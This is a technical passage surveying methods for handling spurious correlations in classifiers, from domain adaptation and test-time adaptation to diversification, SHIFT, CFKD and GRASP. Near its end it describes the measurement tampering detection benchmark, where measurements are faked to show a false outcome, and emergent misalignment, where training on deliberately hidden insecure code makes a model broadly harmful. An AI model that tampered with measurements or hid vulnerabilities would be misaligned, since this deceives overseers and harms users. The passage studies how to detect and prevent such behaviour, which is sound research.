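An algorithm that learns from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs receives the same data in both columns of the table, so it returns the same model. No model can exceed 57.5% accuracy in both cases, although a model can reach 90% in either one. On the 30% of inputs where shape and colour agree, the best answer is the same in both cases. On the other 70%, an answer that is likely to be right in one case is likely to be wrong in the other.

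Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They showed that two assumptions, even together, do not guarantee that any algorithm will succeed if the test inputs can look very different from the training inputs. The first is covariate shift, which means that the probability of each label given the whole input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. The second is that some available classifier is accurate on both the training and the test distribution.

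For example, suppose digit and colour are completely correlated in the training data, so that every 3 is red and every 7 is green, but the test inputs include green 3s. Labelling by shape and labelling by colour both fit the training data perfectly. Either could also be the true rule for the test data without violating the two assumptions. We can tell from the unlabelled green 3s that the rules will disagree on some test inputs, but not which rule is correct.

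Sun and colleagues likewise note that adaptation methods cannot guarantee an optimal result without assumptions about the structure of the shift. Their own assumption corresponds to the case where the developer knows p.

### Correcting the group proportions

Sun and colleagues assume that the images within each group look the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions of the groups change. If label and colour define the groups, shape stays as reliable as it was in training, while r can take any value. Their method needs a label for the spurious feature in the training examples, but only unlabelled inputs from the test distribution:

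1. Train a classifier to predict the group m, with an adjustment for group size that keeps it from exploiting the correlation.
2. Rescale its outputs on labelled held-out training data, so that they are accurate probabilities.
3. Start with group proportions π equal to those in the training data.
4. For each test input x, calculate the probability of each group from the formula below.
5. Replace each π_m with the average probability of group m over the test inputs, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the values settle.
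6. For each test input, add up the probabilities of the groups that share a label, and predict the label with the higher total.

$$p_{\text{test}}(m\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{\text{train}}(m\mid x)}{p_{\text{train}}(m)}\;\pi_m$$

Steps 4 and 5 are an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for estimating quantities that depend on unseen labels. With an agreement rate of 0.30 in the test inputs, the estimate of r starts at its training value of 0.90, falls to 0.81, 0.69 and 0.56, and eventually reaches 0.10. For an image whose shape and colour indicate different labels, the probability of the shape's label rises from 25% to 96%.

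The procedure doesn't need many inputs. In this example, the standard error of the estimate of r is about 0.11 with 64 test inputs and 0.04 with 512. Sun and colleagues used batches of these two sizes on their version of Coloured MNIST, and the larger batches brought the results closer to those of a model that knew the true proportions.

The same pattern appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. Simple classifiers using the same image features predicted sex (AUROC 0.97) better than the disease (0.86). This helps the method because its estimate of the new proportions depends on recognising both sex and disease.

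The correction also changed average accuracy on the standard benchmarks, which are less extreme:

| | Largest group in training | Largest group in test | ERM | With EM correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73% | 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| CelebA | 44% | 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 49% | 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 55% | 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

The correction helps on Waterbirds, where the proportions change most. On CivilComments it scores three points lower than ERM, a gap Sun and colleagues attribute to the features ERM learns for the dominant group. They also report competitive worst-group accuracies, such as 88.4% on Waterbirds, but these come from the model before it is adapted to any test inputs, so they are evidence for training with group labels rather than for adaptation.

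The method's main weakness is its assumption, shared by group DRO, that each group's appearance doesn't change between training and test. A new scanner, for example, could change every image in every group. Sun and colleagues point out that the assumption becomes more plausible as the developer records more factors, but each added factor multiplies the number of groups to estimate. The need for annotations may be a less serious weakness, since the method got good worst-group results in a preliminary experiment with up to 90% of the spurious-feature labels missing from the training data.

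### Stable Feature Boosting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* presents a method that replaces those annotations with several training environments. Stable Feature Boosting first learns a predictor whose relation to the label is the same in all of them, with a penalty such as IRM's. It also learns a second set of features, which may be unstable but should be independent of the stable ones given the label. At test time, it works as follows:

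1. For each unlabelled test input, draw a provisional label at random, using the stable predictor's probabilities.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
3. Correct this classifier for the mistakes in the provisional labels.
4. Add its log-odds to those of the stable predictor, and subtract the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

Step 2 has to leave out the stable features. A model that received both could reproduce the provisional labels perfectly by ignoring colour, and would learn nothing from them. For two labels, 0 and 1, the correction in step 3 is

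$$\Pr(Y{=}1\mid U)=\frac{\Pr(\hat Y{=}1\mid U)+\varepsilon_0-1}{\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-1}$$

Here U stands for the unstable features and Ŷ for the provisional label. The provisional label is correct for a share ε₀ of the inputs with true label 0 and a share ε₁ of the inputs with true label 1.

With p = 0.75, a provisional label is right 62.5% of the time, because the random draw adds errors of its own. If r is 0.10 in the test data, 40% of images whose colour indicates label 1 get the provisional label 1. The formula then gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, the correct value. The small classifier is now more informative than the shape model that supplied its labels. The paper proves that any stable predictor better than chance is enough, given unlimited unlabelled data. But if the predictor is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero, so small sampling errors cause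 large errors in the estimate.

The paper's synthetic test closely matches the running example. The stable feature is right 75% of the time, and the unstable one is right 95% and 70% of the time in two training environments and 10% in the test. The other two columns show Coloured MNIST and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours:

| | Synthetic data | Coloured MNIST | Camelyon17 |
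|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 27.9% | 90.2% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.7% | 90.2% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, before adaptation | 74.7% | 70.6% | 89.8% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, after adaptation | 89.2% | 88.1% | 90.3% |

On Coloured MNIST, the adapted model came within two points of the 89.9% scored by a network trained on labelled test data. On PACS, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points in each of the four domains. On Camelyon17, it gave no real advantage over ERM, which already does well there. In the synthetic test, the researchers chose the settings on a labelled validation domain where the unstable feature was right only 60% of the time. Validation accuracy therefore already favoured models that relied on the stable feature.

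The proof requires the two kinds of feature to be independent given the label. Without this condition, p = 0.75 and an agreement rate of 0.30 imply only that r lies between 0.05 and 0.55. If r is 0.55, a model that uses the estimate of 0.10 and answers the opposite of colour is right 45% of the time, 30 points worse than one that follows shape. Photographs could easily violate the condition, since fog can hide both the bird and its background. The paper finds no reason to expect independence in PACS or Camelyon17. Adaptation did no harm on either, which is encouraging, but they are only two datasets.

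### Matching the input distributions

Many adaptation methods make no explicit assumption about which feature is stable. They train a network to compute features that have the same distribution on training and test inputs, in the hope that a classifier that works on the training features will also work on the test features. DANN, for example, trains a second network to tell from the features whether an input came from the training or test data, and trains the first network to make the second fail.

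On the coloured digits, matching the feature distributions of training and test inputs favours the wrong feature. Shape and colour agree on 70% of training inputs and 30% of test inputs, so the distributions differ if the network keeps both features. They match perfectly if it keeps only one, either shape or colour, because each shape and each colour is as common in the test as in training. The network then keeps colour because it gives a lower training loss.

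Matching can even favour the spurious feature. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo et al., 2026) treats the three largest Waterbirds groups as training data and the smallest, waterbirds on land, as the test distribution. Land backgrounds make up 74% of the training images and waterbirds make up 22%, while every test image shows a waterbird on land. The distribution of backgrounds therefore differs much less between training and test than the distribution of birds does.

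Their own method allows for uncertainty about the test labels instead of matching features:

1. Train a network on all the training data and remove its last layer.
2. Draw ten random subsamples, each a fifth the size of the training set, and fit a simple classifier on the network's features for each.
3. Give every unlabelled test input a provisional label that is a weighted average of the ten predictions.
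4. Move the weights, within a limit, towards the predictions that the current model fits worst, and shift the test features slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Update the model to lower this worst-case loss, and repeat steps 3 to 5.

The figures below are accuracies on the smallest group, which on CelebA is blond men and on this version of Coloured MNIST is green zeros:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
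|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Robust method, tuned on labelled test images | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Robust method, tuned without them | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO, trained with labelled test images | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

The method gains 38.9 points over ERM on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Coloured MNIST. DANN does worse than ERM on the first two, as the argument about matching would suggest. These gains depend partly on tuning with a few labelled test images, but most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA remains without them.

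A more serious problem is that all the test images within a dataset have the same label. A model that answered "waterbird" for every photograph would score 100% on this version of Waterbirds. Since the results cover only the smallest group, they do not show how many landbirds the adapted model would misclassify.

How the method could make the model rely on the bird is also unclear. Kim and colleagues argue that a random subsample may happen to resemble one subpopulation. But each of the ten Waterbirds subsamples has about 950 images, including roughly 37 landbirds on water, give or take six, so the correlation is nearly the same in all of them. The adapted model may instead have moved towards predicting the same class for every test image. This would fit the small gain on Coloured MNIST, where almost all of ERM's predictions are wrong to begin with. A test set with all four groups would show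 which explanation is right.

### Adapting by confidence

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, without returning to the training data. Tent, an early method, makes the model more confident by minimising the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the labels). This works if the model's answers are mostly right. But a network that relies on the background to classify birds is also confident that a duck on a lawn is a landbird, and Tent increases that confidence.

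*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate right answers from wrong ones by changing each image in two ways. One change shuffles patches, which destroys shape. The other alters the average and spread of the features in an early layer, which changes qualities such as colour and contrast but keeps the shape.

If the probability of the predicted label falls sharply after shuffling but not after the change in style, their method, DualTTA, treats the prediction as probably correct and makes the model more confident in it. If the pattern is reversed, it makes the model less confident. It leaves other inputs out of the update. DeYO, an earlier method, also uses shuffled patches but only reinforces predictions. These are the worst-group accuracies:

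| | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.1% | 62.9% |
| Tent | 9.0% | 55.0% |
| DeYO | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA | 68.8% | 72.5% |

Tent lowers worst-group accuracy on both datasets, although it slightly raises average accuracy on Waterbirds. DualTTA gains 49 points on Coloured MNIST and 10 on Waterbirds, but DeYO already achieves almost all of the Waterbirds gain. As with the shuffled patches of Puli and colleagues, the unlabelled inputs are useful only if the developer knows beforehand that the core feature is a shape. If the task were to recognise a fabric by its texture, the same test could favour the wrong predictions.

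Nguyen and colleagues also compared their selection with the true labels on 50,000 corrupted ImageNet photographs. They found that 71% of the predictions the method reinforced were right and 82% of those it weakened were wrong. The selection is useful but makes many errors, even on data without a deliberately introduced spurious correlation.

### Learning several models that disagree

Diversification methods train several models that all fit the training data but give different answers on unlabelled test inputs. Someone then chooses which model, and so which feature, to use. If colour predicts the label perfectly in training, one model may use colour and another shape. Training a single network would probably produce only the colour model.

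DivDis, the method of *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several final layers, called heads. It minimises each head's loss on the training data and the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the test inputs. Mutual information measures how strongly the predictions depend on each other, and is zero when they are independent. In a simple two-dimensional task, two heads first learned similar boundaries, which diverged only after about 100 training steps. On CelebA with complete correlations between four pairs of attributes, DivDis did better than earlier methods in all but one setting.

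*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, which directly rewards models for giving different answers on inputs outside the training distribution. The goal is to train a set of models that covers the possible solutions widely enough for one of them to be close to the best model for the new data.

Both methods depend on how often shape and colour conflict in the unlabelled inputs. Suppose one head follows shape and the other follows colour, with each answer equally common:

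| Inputs on which shape and colour conflict | Disagreement between the heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

A method that rewards disagreement favours this pair of heads most when every input is a conflict, while one that penalises mutual information favours it most when half are. If every input is a conflict, the mutual-information method penalises the pair as heavily as two identical heads, because each head's answer determines the other's. When conflicts are rare, heads that differ on ordinary images for some irrelevant reason can score better under either method. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* studied both methods and, as this would suggest, found such methods highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

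The unlabelled inputs are therefore another source of knowledge about the test distribution. A developer who takes them from a balanced benchmark, as *Diversify and Disambiguate* did with its validation sets, gets many conflicts, while photographs from a real site may contain very few. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of disagreement training that needs no separate set of unlabelled inputs. This version doesn't depend on where such inputs come from, but it also lacks the evidence they provide about what will change.

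*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) introduces ACE, a method that trains models on their own predictions and encourages them to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled inputs. This suits a mixture of ordinary images and conflicts better than encouraging disagreement on every input. ACE matched or outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks with complete correlations and remained robust when the correlation was incomplete. Developers can also build in prior knowledge, possibly including a rough idea of how common conflicts are.

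### Who makes the final choice

After diversification, the developer still has to decide which model to use. *Diversify and Disambiguate* suggests a small number of labelled test examples and gives a bound on how many are enough. To pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels from random test inputs, where Δ is the difference in error between the best head and the second best. If one head follows shape with 25% error and the other follows colour with 90% error, 21 labels are enough for 95% certainty. If their errors differ by five points, the bound rises to about 3,500.

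Labels are much more informative on inputs where the heads disagree. In the example with an agreement rate of 0.30, when shape and colour conflict, shape is right 96% of the time in one of the first table's two cases and 4% in the other. If the developer initially thinks the two cases equally likely, a single labelled conflict gives odds of 27 to 1 in favour of one of them. No number of unlabelled inputs could do this. But a developer who uses that label has moved into the known-test setting.

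ACE also offers a score for choosing models without labels. The score can identify a training run whose models fit the training data and disagree in the intended way. It can't show which model has learned the bird, because the training data and the unlabelled inputs would look the same if the background were the core feature. Someone has to supply that information, perhaps by checking which model sorts by species on a few images where bird and background conflict.

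For some tasks, the people who would have to choose can't easily check the answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built such tasks in 2023 for *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection*. Each example comes with several measurements meant to show whether some desired outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, either the outcome occurred (a real positive) or something tampered with the measurements (a fake positive). The task is to tell real positives from fake ones. The developer has a trusted set without tampering and a larger untrusted set that may contain it.

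In the trusted set, positive measurements and the real outcome occur together, so a model could learn either. The outcome corresponds to the core feature in the digit example, the measurements to the spurious feature, and fake positives to the examples where the two conflict. One method in the benchmark treats examples whose measurements contradict each other as known cases of tampering, and trains a small classifier to separate them from the trusted examples. The classifier sometimes generalizes to fake positives, where the measurements all agree.

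ACE achieved competitive results on this benchmark without access to the measurements in the untrusted set, so it could treat those examples as unlabelled inputs, like photographs from a new site. The paper describes this as an early application with important limitations. A developer who has the untrusted measurements could reject any model whose predictions always match them. This would rule out the model that has learned only to predict measurements, but a remaining model could still have learned something other than the outcome. To confirm that it recognises fake positives, the developer would need a few examples that someone has checked by other means.

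## When training data contains no exception and no test data exists

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The developer has no other biographies, not even unlabelled ones. A rule based on gender and a rule based on profession give the same answer for every biography the developer has. Methods that depend on groups have nothing to balance, because two of the four groups, female professors and male nurses, are empty. Diversification methods have no inputs on which the two rules could disagree.

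### Classifiers that behave identically

Researchers call the general problem "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers". A description of a task in words, such as "classify these people by profession", implies a distribution D of correctly labelled inputs. The developer has examples only from D_a, an ambiguous part of D. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, satisfy C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in D_a, but one is more accurate on D as a whole, and the developer has to find out which.

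When a correlation is complete, accuracy on more examples from D_a can't distinguish a classifier that follows the intended rule from one that follows the spurious correlation. In practice, the two may differ in confidence, but the more confident one isn't guaranteed to follow the intended rule.

In the hard form of the problem, the developer has no inputs from D outside D_a. In the relaxed form, the developer has some of these inputs, such as biographies of female professors, but no labels for them. The measurement tampering benchmark is an example of the relaxed form. In both forms, the developer may use unrelated unlabelled text, including a language model's pretraining text, and may examine the classifiers' internals.

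Puli and colleagues' theorem rules out a general solution that uses only inputs and labels. But the developer also has the task description, which makes it clear that the classifier should predict profession, not gender. The developer still has to use that knowledge, either to influence what the classifier learns or to find out what it has learned.

### What language models learn by default

In 2026, researchers tested which of two perfectly correlated features a language model learns when nobody intervenes. They chose 37 binary features of text, including language (Spanish or English), tone, the presence of code, and whether a passage contains lies. In one test, all the training passages were either code with Spanish text or prose in English. The researchers then gave the classifier English code and Spanish prose, and it sorted them by language.

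The 37 features form 663 usable pairs. Each pair can be correlated in two ways (Spanish can go with code or with prose), which gives 1,326 contests. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the right feature values. The researchers ran the contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using two methods. One was to fine-tune the whole model, and the other was to leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

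They found that a single number per feature, its strength s, predicts most of the results. If d is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature A rather than feature B on the passages where the two conflict, then

$$d_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B$$

This works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. To test it, the researchers estimated the strengths without one pair, then predicted which of its two features would win. The nats in the table are units of log-odds, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

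| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| A beats C, when A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average gain when the losing feature is made more intense | 3.7 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Effect of naming the intended feature in the prompt | Usually moves towards it | Hardly any |

For probes, a short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose feature A shifts a passage's average activation by +u_A or −u_A, depending on its value, and feature B shifts it by +u_B or −u_B. In training, the two classes differ by 2(u_A + u_B), so a simple probe points in the direction u_A + u_B. A test passage with the first value of A and the second value of B lies at u_A − u_B from the centre, and its score is

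$$(u_A+u_B)\cdot(u_A-u_B)=\|u_A\|^2-\|u_B\|^2$$

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature moves the activations further. If language moves them by 3 units and code by 2, the score is 3² − 2² = 5 in favour of language. The score doesn't depend on how important either feature is to the task. This account explains fine-tuning less well, and the researchers could not establish why.

Language and "leetspeak" (digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's reference to itself as an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned model was given an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, and it favored the label for unemotional text by odds of about 270 to 1. Training a lie detector on data where lies also differ in tone is therefore likely to produce a tone detector.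 In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the four weak features were all stronger under fine-tuning, but only harmful advice improved much.

A developer can partly correct this by stating the intended rule in the prompt, such as "sort passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else". Under fine-tuning, this moved most classifiers towards the named feature, although a few of the strongest features had less influence when named. In the larger model it worked well even for lying. It hardly affected probes, because naming a feature changes the model's answer more than its representation of the passage. Prompting is an easy way to supply knowledge of the core feature, but the resulting shift may be too small to change which feature determines the classification.

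Feature strength doesn't explain every result. When confident passages were cheerful and hedged ones gloomy, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. To test whether partial evidence against the correlation helps, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the other. This was enough in 69% of cases, but it failed systematically when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats.

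An automated AI system carried out most of the experiments on the researchers' instructions, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. They worry most about how the passages were generated. The probe ranking was nearly identical in four other models, which suggests it is not specific to one network, but a flaw in the passages could have affected all the models in the same way.

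The strengths also come from tests on passages that break the correlation. A developer in the hard setting has no such passages, and would have to assume that strengths measured elsewhere apply to their data. Even then, a strength only predicts which feature a model will learn, not which one the developer wants.

### Finding and removing the features a classifier uses

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a method for looking inside a classifier that has already learned the wrong rule. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to break a language model's activations down into a dictionary of features that a person can often interpret.

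They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. A second set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, served to measure the result. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each dictionary feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous training set, and keep the most influential ones.
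2. For each of these features, have a person read passages that activate it most strongly, along with the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the features judged irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same ambiguous training set.

Step 1 asks how the loss m on an input x would change if a feature's activation a became zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the simplest version of the calculation uses the gradient:

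$$m(x\mid a=0)-m(x)\;\approx\;-a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 has an estimated effect of 0.6, which means the classifier would do worse without it. Marks and colleagues used gradients at ten points between zero and the actual activation, which is slower but more accurate.

This left 67 features. One responded to words such as "nurse" and "nursing", another to female names, and a third made words such as "himself" and "beard" more likely. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, nearly all because they concerned gender. The table gives results on the balanced set, where a classifier that ignored gender completely would predict it correctly half the time:

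| | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
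| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck, an earlier kind of method, gives a classifier only measures of how close a text is to each concept in a list. It also needs no training examples that break the correlation, and it did surprisingly well.

The original classifier mostly learned gender, although its training labels recorded profession. Removing the 55 features raised its accuracy for profession by 27 points. Retraining on the same ambiguous data then added almost five more points without restoring the dependence on gender, presumably because the classifier could no longer detect gender from the features it had used before. The final classifier's worst-group accuracy came within three points of that of a classifier trained on balanced labels.

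Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with labels. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these gave the same average accuracy as removing the features chosen by human judgement, but a lower worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not run SHIFT on individual neurons, because almost none had a meaning a person could recognise.

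Better sparse autoencoders improve the first stage. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoders with specialised ones meant to capture rare concepts, which raised worst-group accuracy after SHIFT from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, accuracy was nearly the same, at 89.5% with the specialised autoencoders and 89.0% with the general ones.

### Whether Bias in Bios needed SHIFT

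Critics deleted pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a linear classifier on the ambiguous set. On activations from the model's layer 1, this much simpler procedure matched SHIFT after retraining, reaching 93.7% for profession and 89.2% on the worst group. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, it reached 86.5%. A developer in the hard setting could not have compared the two layers, because the comparison requires the balanced set. Still, the test shows that most of the gender signal in this dataset lies in a short list of words.

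SHIFT may have worked largely by removing those words. When the critics removed only the 10 features that directly follow the model's word embeddings, where each word still has a fixed representation, the classifier scored 85.6% on average and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing only the other 45 features, which come later in the model, gave 84% and 58.5%. This was still a large gain over the original classifier, so the later features evidently matter, but removing them helped less than removing the much smaller number of features tied to single words.

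SHIFT's supporters concede that it did not beat the simple baseline here. They distinguish between showing that a method works as intended and showing that it works better than the alternatives, and Bias in Bios supports only the first claim. They also point out that a developer must already know that gender is the problem to delete gendered words, while SHIFT can reveal a correlation that nobody had noticed. This is an advantage in principle, but the experimenters built the correlation into the data themselves, so the experiment hardly tested whether SHIFT can find an unknown one.

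A fairer comparison would use a spurious feature that no list of words captures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, moved towards this by adding Amazon reviews, with product category and rating as the two correlated labels. They report that removing dictionary features also improves biased classifiers on these reviews, and in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. But product categories also have their own vocabulary, so someone would have to try word deletion on the same reviews before concluding that the dictionary is needed.

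Another objection is that SHIFT doesn't solve the hard form of the problem. The sparse autoencoders were trained on The Pile, a broad collection of text that very probably mentions male nurses and female professors, and the passages used to interpret their features came from it too. If the person in step 2 recognises a gender feature because it responds to women in every profession, the method is using unlabelled exceptions from The Pile, which would place the experiment closer to the relaxed form.

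SHIFT's defenders reply that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough to interpret the features. The nurses' biographies would show that a feature responds to "she" and "her". They could not rule out that it responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be a strange feature for a language model to have. The person interpreting the feature would therefore rely on plausibility instead of data. This is convincing for gendered pronouns, but less so for a subtle feature in a large model, where several interpretations may be plausible. Even SHIFT's defenders expect more difficulty there.

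The objection also applies to pretraining. Pythia-70M has separate features for gender and profession at least partly because its pretraining text did not tie them together completely. A network trained from scratch only on male professors and female nurses might well form a single feature for both, which inspection could not separate. This happened when Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on completely correlated digits and vehicles. The networks' features retained little information about the vehicle.

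### Generating the missing exceptions

For images, a developer can sometimes create the exceptions instead. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do this with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). "Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The method repeats these steps:

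1. Take a training image and use an image generator to change it, as little as possible, until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. Show the original and the changed image to a "teacher", who decides whether the core feature has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the changed image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies on gender. To change its prediction for an image of a blond woman to "not blond", the generator may produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the image enters the training data with the label "blond". This adds the kind of example that was missing. The teacher needs to recognise blond hair but does not have to know in advance that gender is the problem.

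CFKD also uses the teacher for model selection. Its score is the proportion of changed validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of the core feature:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{N_{\text{accepted}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

A classifier that relies on gender would score low, because many of the images that change its prediction would leave the hair the same.

Bender and colleagues report that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on five datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that every correction method it compares, except CFKD, needs group labels. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version of the Camelyon17 tissue images with no minority groups in the training data, so a classifier learns a hospital's staining instead of the tissue's appearance.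 The paper describes CFKD as known to handle this case.

CFKD changes the problem more than it solves its hard form, because each generated image that the teacher labels is a labelled example from outside the ambiguous set. The method also needs a generator that can draw combinations missing from the training data and a teacher that can judge them. Because a person can't label thousands of images for every experiment, Bender and colleagues also allow an "oracle" teacher, a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Results with an oracle show what CFKD can do with a very reliable teacher, but the oracle was trained on the kind of data that the developer is assumed not to have.

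### Reading the spurious factor from a weight update

SHIFT and CFKD both ask a person to judge many items. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, from May 2026, instead looks for the spurious factor in the weights. Its main examples concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Every example in the insecure-code dataset shows both the task of writing vulnerable code and the persona of someone who hides the vulnerabilities on purpose, so nothing in the training data separates the two.

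The method, GRASP, applies to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small correction ΔW to each of many weight matrices. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual, and for each correction find the pair of directions u and v, one in the layer's output and one in its input, that accounts for the largest part of ΔW.
2. Discard the fine-tuned weights and keep only these directions.
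3. Fine-tune again from the start, and remove the component along this pair from every gradient g:

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g-(u^{\top}g\,v)\,u v^{\top}$$

The model keeps whatever it already represented along these directions, but the second round of fine-tuning adds almost nothing to it.

The largest part of ΔW represents the spurious factor only under three assumptions. The factor has to push the weights in the same direction in every training example, with only the size of the push varying. The task has to be complex, so that its average gradient is spread about evenly over many directions, r of them. And the spurious push has to be much larger than the task's, on the reasoning that a pretrained model did not expect the factor to accompany the task and so has more to learn about it. If u_S and v_S are the true spurious directions, ᾱ is the average size of the spurious push, and μ is the task's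 average gradient, the paper proves that

$$|u^{\top}u_S|\,|v^{\top}v_S|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\|\mu\|}{\bar\alpha\sqrt r}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right)$$

where N is the number of training examples and τ measures how much the task's gradient varies between them. The left side is 1 if the method finds the directions exactly. If the spurious push is five times the size of the task's average gradient and r is 16, the first error term is 0.1. If the two are equally large and r is 4, the term is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. More data reduces only the second error term.

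The paper tests GRASP on insecure code, subtly wrong medical advice, and Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% lean to the political right and the rest are neutral. The table shows misaligned answers as a share of the coherent answers to general questions. The medical score, from 0 to 5, measures how well the model gives subtly wrong advice, because that is what this dataset trains it to do.

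| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, misaligned answers | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code, task performance | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice, misaligned answers | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice, task score (0–5) | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Finance, right-leaning answers on politics (0–1) | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Finance, substance of the advice (0–5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

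On insecure code, GRASP removed the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. A version that found the direction from labelled examples of good and bad answers still gave 3.3% misaligned answers after two passes through the data. On medical advice, deleting the direction from the model's activations during use reduced misalignment slightly further, to 0.3%, but lowered the task score to 1.18 and led to 65 refusals in 800 answers. This supports blocking new learning along the direction and leaving the existing representation alone.

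The finance results are weaker. The correlation is incomplete because 30% of the posts are neutral, and GRASP removed a little more than half of the political drift. Fine-tuning with GRASP produced more substantial advice than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the original model's advice was more substantial than either.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about size, which replaces the idea that the spurious feature is easier to learn with the idea that it is more surprising to the pretrained model. This fits an earlier experiment in which broad misalignment did not appear when the same insecure code came with an educational purpose, presumably because a pretrained model already treats bad examples from teachers as likely. But some tasks are new to a model and simple enough to push its weights in one direction. The task could then account for the largest part of the update, and GRASP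 would prevent the model from learning it.

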